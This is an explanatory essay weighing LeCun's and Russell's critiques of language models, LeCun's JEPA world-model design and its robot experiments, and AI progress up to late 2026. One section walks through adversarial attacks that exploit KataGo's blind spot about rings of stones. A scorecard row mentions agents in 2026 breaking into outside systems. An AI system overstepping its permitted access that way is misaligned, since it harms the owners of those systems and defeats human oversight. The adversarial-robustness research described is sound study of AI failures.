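Text is much denser than direct observation. The sentence "things fall when you let go of them" sums up thousands of observations, but it leaves out nearly everything a person needs to catch a falling cup. LeCun's main complaint is that text lacks these details, because people rarely write down what everyone learns in infancy.

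Children born blind also become intelligent, so the optic nerve cannot fully explain children's intelligence. LeCun could reply, as he told Fridman, that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision. Children also inherit a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network starts with random weights. Some of what LeCun credits to four years of looking may come from that inheritance.

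The comparison supports the modest conclusion that the physical world offers much knowledge that text lacks. It does not show that developers will run short of data, because LeCun's slides equate the child's 16,000 hours with 30 minutes of YouTube uploads. Learning from video is the harder problem, and LeCun proposes JEPA to solve it.

### The four missing abilities

LeCun told Fridman that intelligent beings have four essential abilities: understanding the physical world, remembering things over long periods, reasoning and planning. He said language models have none of these or have them only in "a very primitive way". He gave Thompson the same list in 2025, with slightly softer wording.

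LeCun's evidence about the physical world is mostly a contrast he often draws between robots and children, who can learn in minutes to clear a table and fill a dishwasher. He connects it with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers but things people do without thinking are hard.

LeCun told Fridman that the reality behind a machine's intelligence "could be simulated". He does not say that an intelligent machine needs a body or must learn from the physical world. This is more favorable to language models than he seems to intend. When developers train a model by having it write programs, run them and read the results, it learns from a kind of reality that nobody has described for it in advance. That reality is narrow and has no physical objects in it, but the model can learn from it about causes and effects inside a computer,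 where a lot of economically important work now takes place.

Today's language models also lack lasting memory. A conversation does not normally change a model's parameters, so the model can use only what those parameters already contain and what appears in its context window, the stretch of text it can read at one time. Russell made this point in his Senate testimony and said it left language models unsuited to "an extended existence". Developers now let models save notes and search them later. The notes help a model as a diary helps someone who cannot form new memories, but they do not give it a new skill the way practice does for a person.

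LeCun's view of AI reasoning is the most outdated. In his 2024 slides, he wrote that language models are bad at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as calculators. In October 2026 he acknowledged that AI can prove mathematical theorems. Russell's 2023 example is also outdated. He pointed out that language models still could not reliably add long numbers, despite millions of examples in their training data.

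People plan roughly at first and fill in the details as they go. LeCun told Fridman that "nobody really knows" how to make AI do this, because a machine would have to learn the right levels of detail for itself. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from a chair, and so on down to muscle movements that last thousandths of a second. Nobody could plan the whole trip at that level, because it would take too much computation and because nobody knows in advance how long the taxi will take.

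A language model can write out the upper levels of such a plan because people have described many journeys. LeCun answers that the words for those levels get their meaning from people's shared experience of the lower ones, and a language model lacks that experience. This is a serious difficulty for a robot, but it matters less for work done entirely on a computer, where the lowest level is a typed command that a language model can produce directly.

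As of December 2026, LeCun's criticisms of memory and physical understanding hold up much better than his criticism of reasoning, and his criticism of planning falls in between. He told Fridman that getting all the missing abilities to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". In July 2025 he told Thompson that five years was the shortest time he could imagine for just getting onto a good path to human-level intelligence, and that it would probably take longer.

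### Russell's diagnosis: circuits instead of programs

Russell thinks the problem is what researchers are training. In the 2026 podcast that Stellar Moments summarises, he argued that since 2012 the field has concentrated almost entirely on training circuits, his word for neural networks, and that programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". The wording comes from the summary, but he had already called neural networks circuits in his Senate testimony.

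Addition illustrates the difference. A child learns to add the digits in the right-hand column, carry any tens, move one column left and repeat until the digits run out. A program for this takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length because its loop can run as often as necessary. A circuit has a fixed number of parts, and signals pass through it once, so numbers beyond a certain length need a larger circuit. Someone who learns the program from a few examples can add any two numbers, but a training method that adjusts a circuit may fit all the examples it receives and still produce wrong answers for longer numbers.

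A good reply to Russell is that a computer's processor is also a fixed circuit, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory because it operates repeatedly and can read and write that memory between operations. A reasoning model does something similar when it writes intermediate steps and reads them back. It can also write a program for addition and run it. So the limits of a single pass through a circuit are not necessarily limits of the whole system.

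Russell's concern then becomes whether adjusting a network's weights in training will lead it to the general method or only to a collection of shortcuts that work on familiar cases. According to The Decoder, Brown argues that training can produce general methods. Language models have solved mathematical olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and researchers who examined the inside of the networks found signs that they had developed pathways for doing mathematics that nobody had programmed. This shows that training sometimes produces a real method, but not how often.

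Russell's other complaint is that current systems need far too many examples. He says an AI system may need four or five billion examples to learn something a person learns from four or five. He evidently chose round numbers for effect, since they don't come from any particular experiment.

This seems to conflict with LeCun's comparison with a child. If a four-year-old has already received as much data as the largest language model, or 50 times more, then human learning as a whole takes a lot of data. LeCun thinks children spend their early years building a general model of the world, which later allows a 17-year-old to learn to drive in about 20 hours. He and Russell could both be right, because Russell is comparing only how many examples each learner needs for a new concept. But a language model can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt after its long general training,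 so the fair comparison is between what each can learn from a few examples once that early stage is over.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell lists four conceptual breakthroughs that human-level AI still needs. He repeated at least three of them in an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*:

- Machines need a real understanding of language and the common sense that goes with it.
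- They need to learn cumulatively, so that they build on earlier concepts and theories and do not start from scratch each time.
- They need to discover useful high-level actions for themselves. This is close to LeCun's problem of planning the trip to Paris.
- They need to manage their own thinking, so that they spend their computation on whatever will help them decide what to do.

Russell gave the Senate a slightly different list in July 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT. He asked for a design that necessarily leads to a consistent internal world model, a cumulative way to learn and make discoveries, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods. Language was no longer a separate item, although he still doubted that ChatGPT consulted a coherent model of the world before answering. His evidence, which he called anecdotal, was that it invented facts and contradicted itself on simple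 matters.

Russell's example of what AI could not yet do was building LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away. Its builders relied on hundreds of years of accumulated physics, and Russell saw "not even the beginning of an idea" of how a language model could do something comparable. That is a much harder test than clearing a table, and very few people would pass it alone.

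### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The most detailed evidence for Russell's view comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent can capture by filling every empty point next to it. Players must therefore constantly judge which groups can survive.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. Its developers trained KataGo by having it play against itself many times.

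The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could feed positions into KataGo's network and get the output, but had no access to the weights. It started with random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attack had limited significance. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

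They trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which the researchers judged KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which could take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the attacker was bad at Go and lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14 percent of the computation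 used to train KataGo.

A person can use the same trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, without help from a computer. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. Russell said in his Senate testimony that "an average human player" could beat these programs. That goes somewhat further than the main experiment, whose player was an expert, although other players later beat several Go programs in the same way.

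KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47 percent of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had practised on many more ring positions. They also ran a contest of their own with nine rounds, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Finally, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from the convolutional one in KataGo, to see whether the type of network was to blame. They found a successful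 attack on every program:

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move by the defending program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | A new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the contest | 42% | 65,536 |
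| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A new attacker trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | A retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence made KataGo harder to beat and increased the computation needed to beat it. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that another ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65 percent of games at 4,096 positions but 27 percent at 65,536. Protecting KataGo against an attack that its developers had already seen also took little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

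The defences did not produce a general grasp of rings. People find the different rings much alike and equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples of it. A player who understands that a surrounded group dies can apply this to a ring of any size. KataGo seems to have learned something else, which gives the right answer for almost every group it meets in practice.

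In a comment on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network may pass information about empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This method would be right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. In a ring of stones, the information could presumably travel around the ring and lead the network to count the same empty points twice. He was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was roughly correct, and attributed the problem to a combination of convolutional networks and too few examples.

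The vision transformer's defeat counts against the idea that convolutional networks are the main cause. A shortage of examples remains a plausible cause, since a program that plays only against itself may hardly ever build a ring. This explanation is less damaging to neural networks than Russell's, because more varied practice might solve the problem. But the two explanations overlap, because a person needs very few examples of rings, and KataGo's need for so many shows the poor data efficiency that Russell complains about.

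These experiments show that a system can get superhuman results in ordinary use and still have a basic gap in understanding, which enthusiasts and professionals can miss through years of play. Such a system can be far better than people at a task on average but unreliable when someone is trying to make it fail. This supports LeCun's warning about prompts outside the training data, although KataGo learned only one game, so the experiments do not show that language models have the same weakness.

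### Where the two would send researchers

LeCun and Russell both say that more data and computation will not be enough, and that machines need a model of the world, a lasting memory and a way to plan over long periods. Both still see a role for language models. LeCun expects future systems to use them to turn thoughts into words. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, called them "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", though he added that nobody knew what the other pieces were.

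LeCun would keep neural networks but change what they learn from and what they predict. He would have them learn mainly by watching the world and then plan by searching through possible actions. In his 2024 slides, he recommends abandoning generative models, which try to produce every detail of an image or text, and using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) only when planning fails to produce the expected result. He told Shaastra that he advises graduate students not to work on language models, partly because large companies already have enormous resources for it, and he expected the next revolution to come from robotics.

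Russell would look further outside deep learning. He told the Senate that the core ideas for each breakthrough he considers missing already exist, mostly in other branches of AI, but that nobody has combined them into a working system. He prefers systems that engineers build from parts they understand, with learning inside some of the parts. His examples include AlphaGo, in which neural networks guide a traditional search, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Stellar Moments reports that he praised AlphaFold for its careful use of expert knowledge. By his argument, LeCun's proposal would still consist of trained circuits and might have some of the same faults as a language model.

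The Go results are a problem for both research programmes. KataGo already searches before it acts and predicts the outcome of any move perfectly from the rules of the game, as LeCun wants. It failed because the trained network that evaluated the positions its search reached was wrong about rings. KataGo also has the structure Russell admires in AlphaGo, with neural networks inside a traditional search, but this did not prevent the failure. A program that had learned the rule "a group with no empty neighbours is captured", and used it to evaluate positions, would handle a ring as easily as a straight line. In these experiments, neither deeper search nor a different type of network produced such a program.

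## The design LeCun proposes and how far it has been built

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes a machine that learns how the world works mainly by watching it, and chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. He calls it a position paper and says almost all of its ideas had appeared before. His contribution is mostly to combine them. Every module can pass error signals back to the others, so the calculation that trains a neural network can also improve a plan of action.

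### The six modules

VentureBeat gives the example of a robot that has to drive in a nail and has no hammer. The six modules would divide the job as follows:

- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Here it would make the robot look for heavy, solid objects.
- The perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
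- The world model predicts the result of an action, such as hitting the nail with a stone.
- The cost module gives each state, real or predicted, a single number for how bad it is.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which covers basic drives such as avoiding damage and keeping the battery charged. It would also hold any safety guardrails. LeCun wants this part to stay fixed, so that neither learning nor outside interference can change it. The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost from past states stored in memory and the costs that followed them. With a good critic, the machine can judge a plan without simulating every consequence.

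When the robot has time to think, one pass through the system has seven steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state. A nail is sticking out of the wall, and a stone and a sponge are within reach.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, perhaps picking up the sponge and striking the nail.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow. The nail does not move.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
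5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until it finds a good plan, such as using the stone.
6. The actor carries out the first action or the first few, and the whole process starts again from a new observation.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later help to train the critic.

Engineers call this model predictive control and have used versions of it since the 1950s. In the classical version they write the equations for the machine and its surroundings by hand, whereas LeCun's machine would learn them.

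Planning like this is slow, and it ties up the machine's only world model. LeCun adds a second mode, in which a separate network learns to imitate the finished plans and then acts immediately without using the world model. He compares the two modes to the slow, deliberate thinking and the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes.

### JEPA and representation collapse

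The world model is the hardest module to build. LeCun wrote that designing and training it was arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the next decades". A network that must predict every pixel of a video has to guess at the texture of a carpet or the movement of each leaf on a tree, which nobody can predict for long. JEPA compares representations instead. A representation is a list of numbers that describes what a piece of video contains. Training works like this:

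1. The training program picks two related pieces of video, x and y. For example, y may be what happens just after x.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a representation s_x.
3. An encoder turns y into a representation s_y.
4. A predictor network takes s_x and produces a guess at s_y, written ŝ_y.
5. The program measures the distance D between the guess and the target:

E = D(s_y, ŝ_y)

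6. It adjusts the networks to make E smaller, then repeats the process with new pieces of video.

If nobody can predict how the leaves will move, the encoder can reduce the error by omitting them from s_y. But some unpredictable things matter, such as which way a car will go at a fork in the road, and a planner needs to consider both branches. LeCun therefore gives the predictor an extra input, z, for information that x does not contain. The predictor could predict that the car goes left when z = 0 and right when z = 1.

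The freedom to leave things out has a serious drawback, called representation collapse. Training changes the target as well as the prediction, so the easiest way to reach zero error is to give every video the same representation. If s_y is always (0, 0), the predictor only has to output (0, 0), and the system learns nothing. A network that predicts pixels cannot collapse in this way, because training cannot change the pixels it has to match.

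One remedy is to include mismatched pairs of videos and train the networks to give them a large error. LeCun thinks this is a poor long-term solution because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He prefers to add penalties to the training objective, as in VICReg, a method that he, Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce introduced in 2021. VICReg has one penalty for numbers that vary too little across a batch of examples and another for numbers that vary together. Suppose the encoder describes each of four clips with two numbers:

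| Representations of the four clips | Result |
|---|---|
| (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5), (5, 5) | Penalty, because neither number varies |
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) | Penalty, because the second number only copies the first |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | No penalty |

Each clip has its own representation only in the last row. The real method first uses another small network to expand the lists of numbers, then applies the penalties to the much longer lists that result.

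*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists penalties of this kind as one of two standard defences. The other is to compute the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's. A training step cannot adjust this copy directly, which makes it harder for the target and the guess to converge on a constant. This works in practice but is something of a trick. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) examines a newer method, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025 in a paper whose subtitle describes it as learning "without the heuristics".

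### Planning as a search

With a world model, planning becomes a search. The machine looks for the actions a_1, …, a_T that minimise the total predicted cost

C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_T)

where the world model computes each state from the one before it and the action taken.

In a simple example, a robot stands on a tiled floor. Its goal is two tiles to the east, and a wall fills the tile in between. The robot can move one tile north, south, east or west, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. The cost of a state is the number of tiles from the robot to the goal, counted along rows and columns and ignoring the wall.

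| Planned moves | Cost of each predicted state | Total |
|---|---|---|
| East | 2 | 2 |
| North | 3 | 3 |
| East, east, east, east | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| North, east, east, south | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 |

A robot that plans one move ahead will keep pushing east against the wall, because every other move takes it further from the goal. If it plans four moves ahead, it finds the way round. There are 4 plans of one move, 256 of four moves and about 1.1 trillion of 20 moves, so finding a long plan requires a more efficient search than trying them all.

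Errors also compound in long plans, because the world model bases each prediction on its previous one. LeCun makes the same criticism of language models. A robot can correct many mistakes by observing the real world after every action and planning again, but this doesn't make the distant part of the plan any more accurate when the robot is choosing its first move.

LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs. The top one predicts far ahead in a few coarse steps, and each state it predicts becomes a target for the more detailed planner beneath it. He called this H-JEPA, for hierarchical JEPA. In 2022 it existed only as a diagram, and he described hierarchical planning as "a largely unsolved problem".

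### V-JEPA 2

Meta ran the first large test of these ideas on real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues including LeCun (2025) trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid patches of each video and trained the network to predict the representations of the missing parts. To prevent collapse, they used the slow-moving copy of the encoder.

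The resulting network was good at recognising movement. A small classifier built on top of it correctly identified the action in 77.3 percent of a standard set of videos of people handling objects. In another test, the system had to predict what someone in a kitchen would do one second later. The right action was among its top five guesses about 40 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

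Watching videos does not teach a network what its own actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The videos included a record of the arm's movements but no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded. They then used the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control arms in two laboratories absent from the training data.

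A person gave the robot a picture of the goal. The system encoded the picture, tried out many possible movements in its world model and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the goal's representation. It made that movement, looked again and planned the next one. The team compared it with Octo, a model that had learned to imitate recorded robot movements. The averages for the two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each, were:

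| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The robot succeeded far more often at picking up a box and placing it elsewhere than at just grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The set-up of each task evidently mattered a great deal, and each task had only 20 trials.

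People also gave the robot a lot of help with the longer tasks. For picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and a picture of the final goal for 4. In a comparison of planning speeds, it looked only one movement ahead, like the robot stuck at the wall, so it relied on the pictures for longer-range planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

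That comparison does support LeCun's case against predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while a planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, describes this as a 15-fold advantage, but the gap in time per candidate movement was about 150-fold, because V-JEPA 2-AC also tested ten times as many candidates (8,000 against 800). V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup correctly in 80 percent of trials, compared with none for the Cosmos planner.

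### Planning at several levels

In 2026 a team from Meta, New York University and other institutions removed the need for the intermediate pictures. Their paper, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, adds a second world model that predicts in larger steps. A planner uses this model to work out an intermediate state, which the original planner then tries to reach.

The team gave a robot arm one picture of the final goal and ran 50 trials with each object. The single-level planner never moved a cup or a box to its destination. The arm has to reach the object first, which can take the arm farther from its position in the goal picture, so a planner that only tries to get closer to that picture fails for the same reason as the robot at the wall. With two levels, the arm succeeded in 70 percent of trials with the cup and 60 percent with the box. Its success at opening and closing drawers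 rose from 30 to 70 percent.

A rival model called π0.5, which turns images and written instructions directly into movements, succeeded 68 percent of the time with the cup and 36 percent with the box. The comparison isn't exact, because π0.5 was given its goals in words. But it was trained on about 77 times as much data, so the result is some evidence for LeCun's approach, at least on these tasks.

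These two levels still shared one kind of representation. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, built something closer to his 2022 diagram, in which each level learns its own representation. They trained systems with up to four levels, where one step at each level covered two steps at the level below.

Their best result came from a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A single-level planner taken from *LeWorldModel* (2026) reached the goal in 18 percent of trials, while a three-level H-JEPA reached it in 73 percent and used less computation to plan. A similar hierarchy whose levels shared one representation succeeded about half as often as H-JEPA, so the separate representations helped, in addition to the division into longer and shorter steps.

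The higher levels also learned to ignore detail, as LeCun had predicted. They kept the robot's position in the maze and lost most of the information about its legs, which move too fast to predict over longer periods. But this happened only where some things changed at least twice as fast as others. In the tasks that involved moving objects, the higher levels discarded little.

Adding levels did not always help. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, a three-level system did badly, probably because the recordings were short and left it with only 58 percent of the single-level system's training examples. In the maze, success was 63 percent with four levels, though the difference from 73 percent may be due to chance. For real robots, Zhang and colleagues also had to train the network to identify which action had led from one state to the next. They tested the system's plans only on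 recorded videos and left control of a physical arm for later work.

All of these plans cover short periods. The higher-level model for the robot arm learned from stretches of up to four seconds. LeCun's usual example of a long plan is a seven-hour flight from New York to Paris. If the lowest level uses quarter-second steps and each level only doubles the step length of the one below, a system needs 18 levels before a single step spans that flight. Bigger jumps between levels would require fewer levels but make each prediction harder.

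Another weakness is that the robot systems predict a single outcome for each action, so they cannot represent uncertainty, such as whether a car will turn left or right. LeCun had described representing several possible futures as perhaps one of the hardest problems his proposal addressed. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a range of outcomes with probabilities. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, the evidence for it so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

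### AMI Labs

LeCun's company is trying to turn this research into products. When he launched it, he wanted to build systems that understand physics, have persistent memory and plan complex actions, Fortune (2025) reports. He chose Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the medical software company Nabla, as chief executive and hoped to raise about $586 million. The company eventually raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from investors that included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

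In a statement quoted by Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, AMI Labs said its systems would predict how actions lead to consequences and plan "under real-world constraints, with an emphasis on safety and reliability". The statement describes the 2022 proposal in commercial language, without promising human-level AI or giving a date.

In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI Labs' work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, also mentions partnerships in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. In October Rabbat, LeCun and several colleagues at AMI Labs published *H-JEPA*. It shows real progress on one of the hardest parts of the design, but controlling a simulated robot in a maze is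 far from running a factory or treating patients. AMI Labs may have better systems that it has not described.

### How complete the design is

By late 2026, researchers had working versions of perception and the world model, and had shown that a planner could use them to control a robot arm. Hierarchical planning, previously only a diagram, worked in small systems. At the end of his 2022 paper, LeCun had listed what was still missing, starting with a demonstration that a hierarchical JEPA could be built and trained from video. Researchers had since done this for simple simulated worlds and, with extra help in training, for recordings of a robot arm.

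The cost module exists only in a very simple form. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, the cost is the distance between the predicted state and a picture of the goal. If the picture shows a cup on a shelf, the cost includes no penalty for knocking over a vase on the way and no further goal once the cup is there. In his paper, LeCun suggests many drives that engineers could write into the intrinsic cost, from curiosity to a dislike of human pain, but does not explain how to turn most of them into numbers that a machine can compute.

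LeCun barely specified the configurator, which he called "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. It is supposed to divide a complex task into smaller goals and prepare every other module for each one, but he left open how it could learn to do this. The hierarchical planners do a little of this when they find intermediate states on the way to a goal, but people still choose the goal, the number of levels and the length of the steps. LeCun also described the short-term memory as "somewhat fuzzy" and doubted whether existing designs for it would work in complex planning.

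Critics noticed these gaps from the start. MIT Technology Review, which saw a draft in 2022, called the vision "far from comprehensive" and thought it raised as many questions as it answered. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a more basic doubt in Jiang (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (Chinese, roughly "In pursuit of AGI, world models advance on many fronts"). She says that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that researchers do not know what such a model should contain or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence. If she is right, LeCun could finish every module and end up with a very capable robot but not human-level AI.

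LeCun has described the design as unfinished. In ZDNET's interview about the paper, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called the paper "sort-of, a working document" and compared himself to someone who knows that people need to build rockets and can explain the basic principles but not the details. In the paper, he warns of "unforeseen obstacles" that would probably take many years to overcome.

LeCun's proposal includes a method for training the world model but none for training the configurator, and the planners built so far plan only seconds ahead. Because of these gaps, the proposal is not a blueprint for human-level AI, and LeCun does not contradict himself by publishing it while saying that nobody has one.

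LeCun's 2019 demand for "a hint of a beginning of a design" is much harder to defend. In *A Path to AI*, slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, LeCun (2017) had sketched a machine with perception, prediction, planning and a working memory that acted to satisfy a partly hard-wired, partly learned objective. The slides contained the main parts of his 2022 proposal almost three years before he told Russell and Bengio that they were arguing about the sex of angels.

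LeCun had answered Russell's concern about fixed objectives by saying that existing AI systems were not autonomous. But the machine he proposes in his 2022 paper is designed to be autonomous, and its ultimate goal is to minimise a fixed intrinsic cost over the long run.

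## What AI systems have done since the limits were predicted

In his 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun said language models were good for help in writing text and code, but not for factual and consistent answers, information newer than their training data, proper behaviour, reasoning, planning, mathematics, or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Two years earlier he had made a more specific prediction, about an object on a moving table. The scorecard below compares his predictions with the record up to December 2026.

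| What LeCun said language models or robots could not do | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning (2024) | Wrong. Language models have proved famous open conjectures |
| Using tools (2024) | Wrong. Agents rely on tools throughout their work |
| Taking in recent information (2024) | True of the network alone, but a search tool gets round it |
| Learning that an object moves with its table (2022) | Wrong, at least for questions put in words |
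| Planning (2024) | Wrong for long, well-defined software tasks. Still largely right for physical ones |
| Factual and consistent answers (2024) | Much better where a program can check the answer. Still a weakness elsewhere |
| Behaving properly (2024) | Still a weakness, as agents showed in 2026 by breaking into outside systems |
| Doing chores like a 10-year-old, or learning to drive like a 17-year-old (2024) | Right so far |

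### Tools, recent information and the moving table

A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so LeCun was right that the network alone contains no information about later events. Developers addressed this limit by connecting models to search engines. The model writes a query, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the context window for the model to read. The model can use a calculator or a database in the same way. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through many such steps.

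In a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained anything so obvious, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object. They had presumably learned the principle from many sentences about trays, carts and trains, none of which stated it outright.

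This undermines LeCun's claim that a fact must appear in text before a model can learn it from text, but it weakens his broader point about physical understanding less. A waiter also has to know how sharply a tray can turn before the glasses tip over, and a correct sentence about trays doesn't help much with that.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same slides, LeCun demonstrated Meta's image generator with a prompt for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. On 20 November 2026, two years and eight months after the lecture, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a real proof that he had found with Claude, the company's language model.

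The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of those zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). They released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, without a conventional paper. A small program called a kernel checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from the rules of logic and from earlier steps.

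A proof that a computer has checked perfectly can still mislead people if it proves a different theorem from the one they had in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out such a mismatch within a day. They isolated the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

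Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran many of these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a language model also used tools to help check the proof, which a language model had helped to write. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules.

The proof's length makes it a good test of LeCun's argument about compounding error. A model that wrote 17 million lines in one pass, without correcting anything, would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of making no mistakes. No model is nearly that reliable. But Lean rejects faulty steps, which can then be replaced. An outside checker was enough, without the major redesign of the model that LeCun thought necessary.

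### VP, VNP and new ideas

A sceptic might suspect that Alpöge supplied the ideas and Claude did the labour. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another old conjecture, and people seem to have contributed much less to them.

The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula written out in full has about 2.4 billion billion terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly n³ operations for a table with n rows, or about 8,000 when n is 20. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no shortcut of this kind, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

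Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bounds that the two companies proved. Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who works on such problems. By Anthropic's proof, any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about

e^(c (log n)^(4/3))

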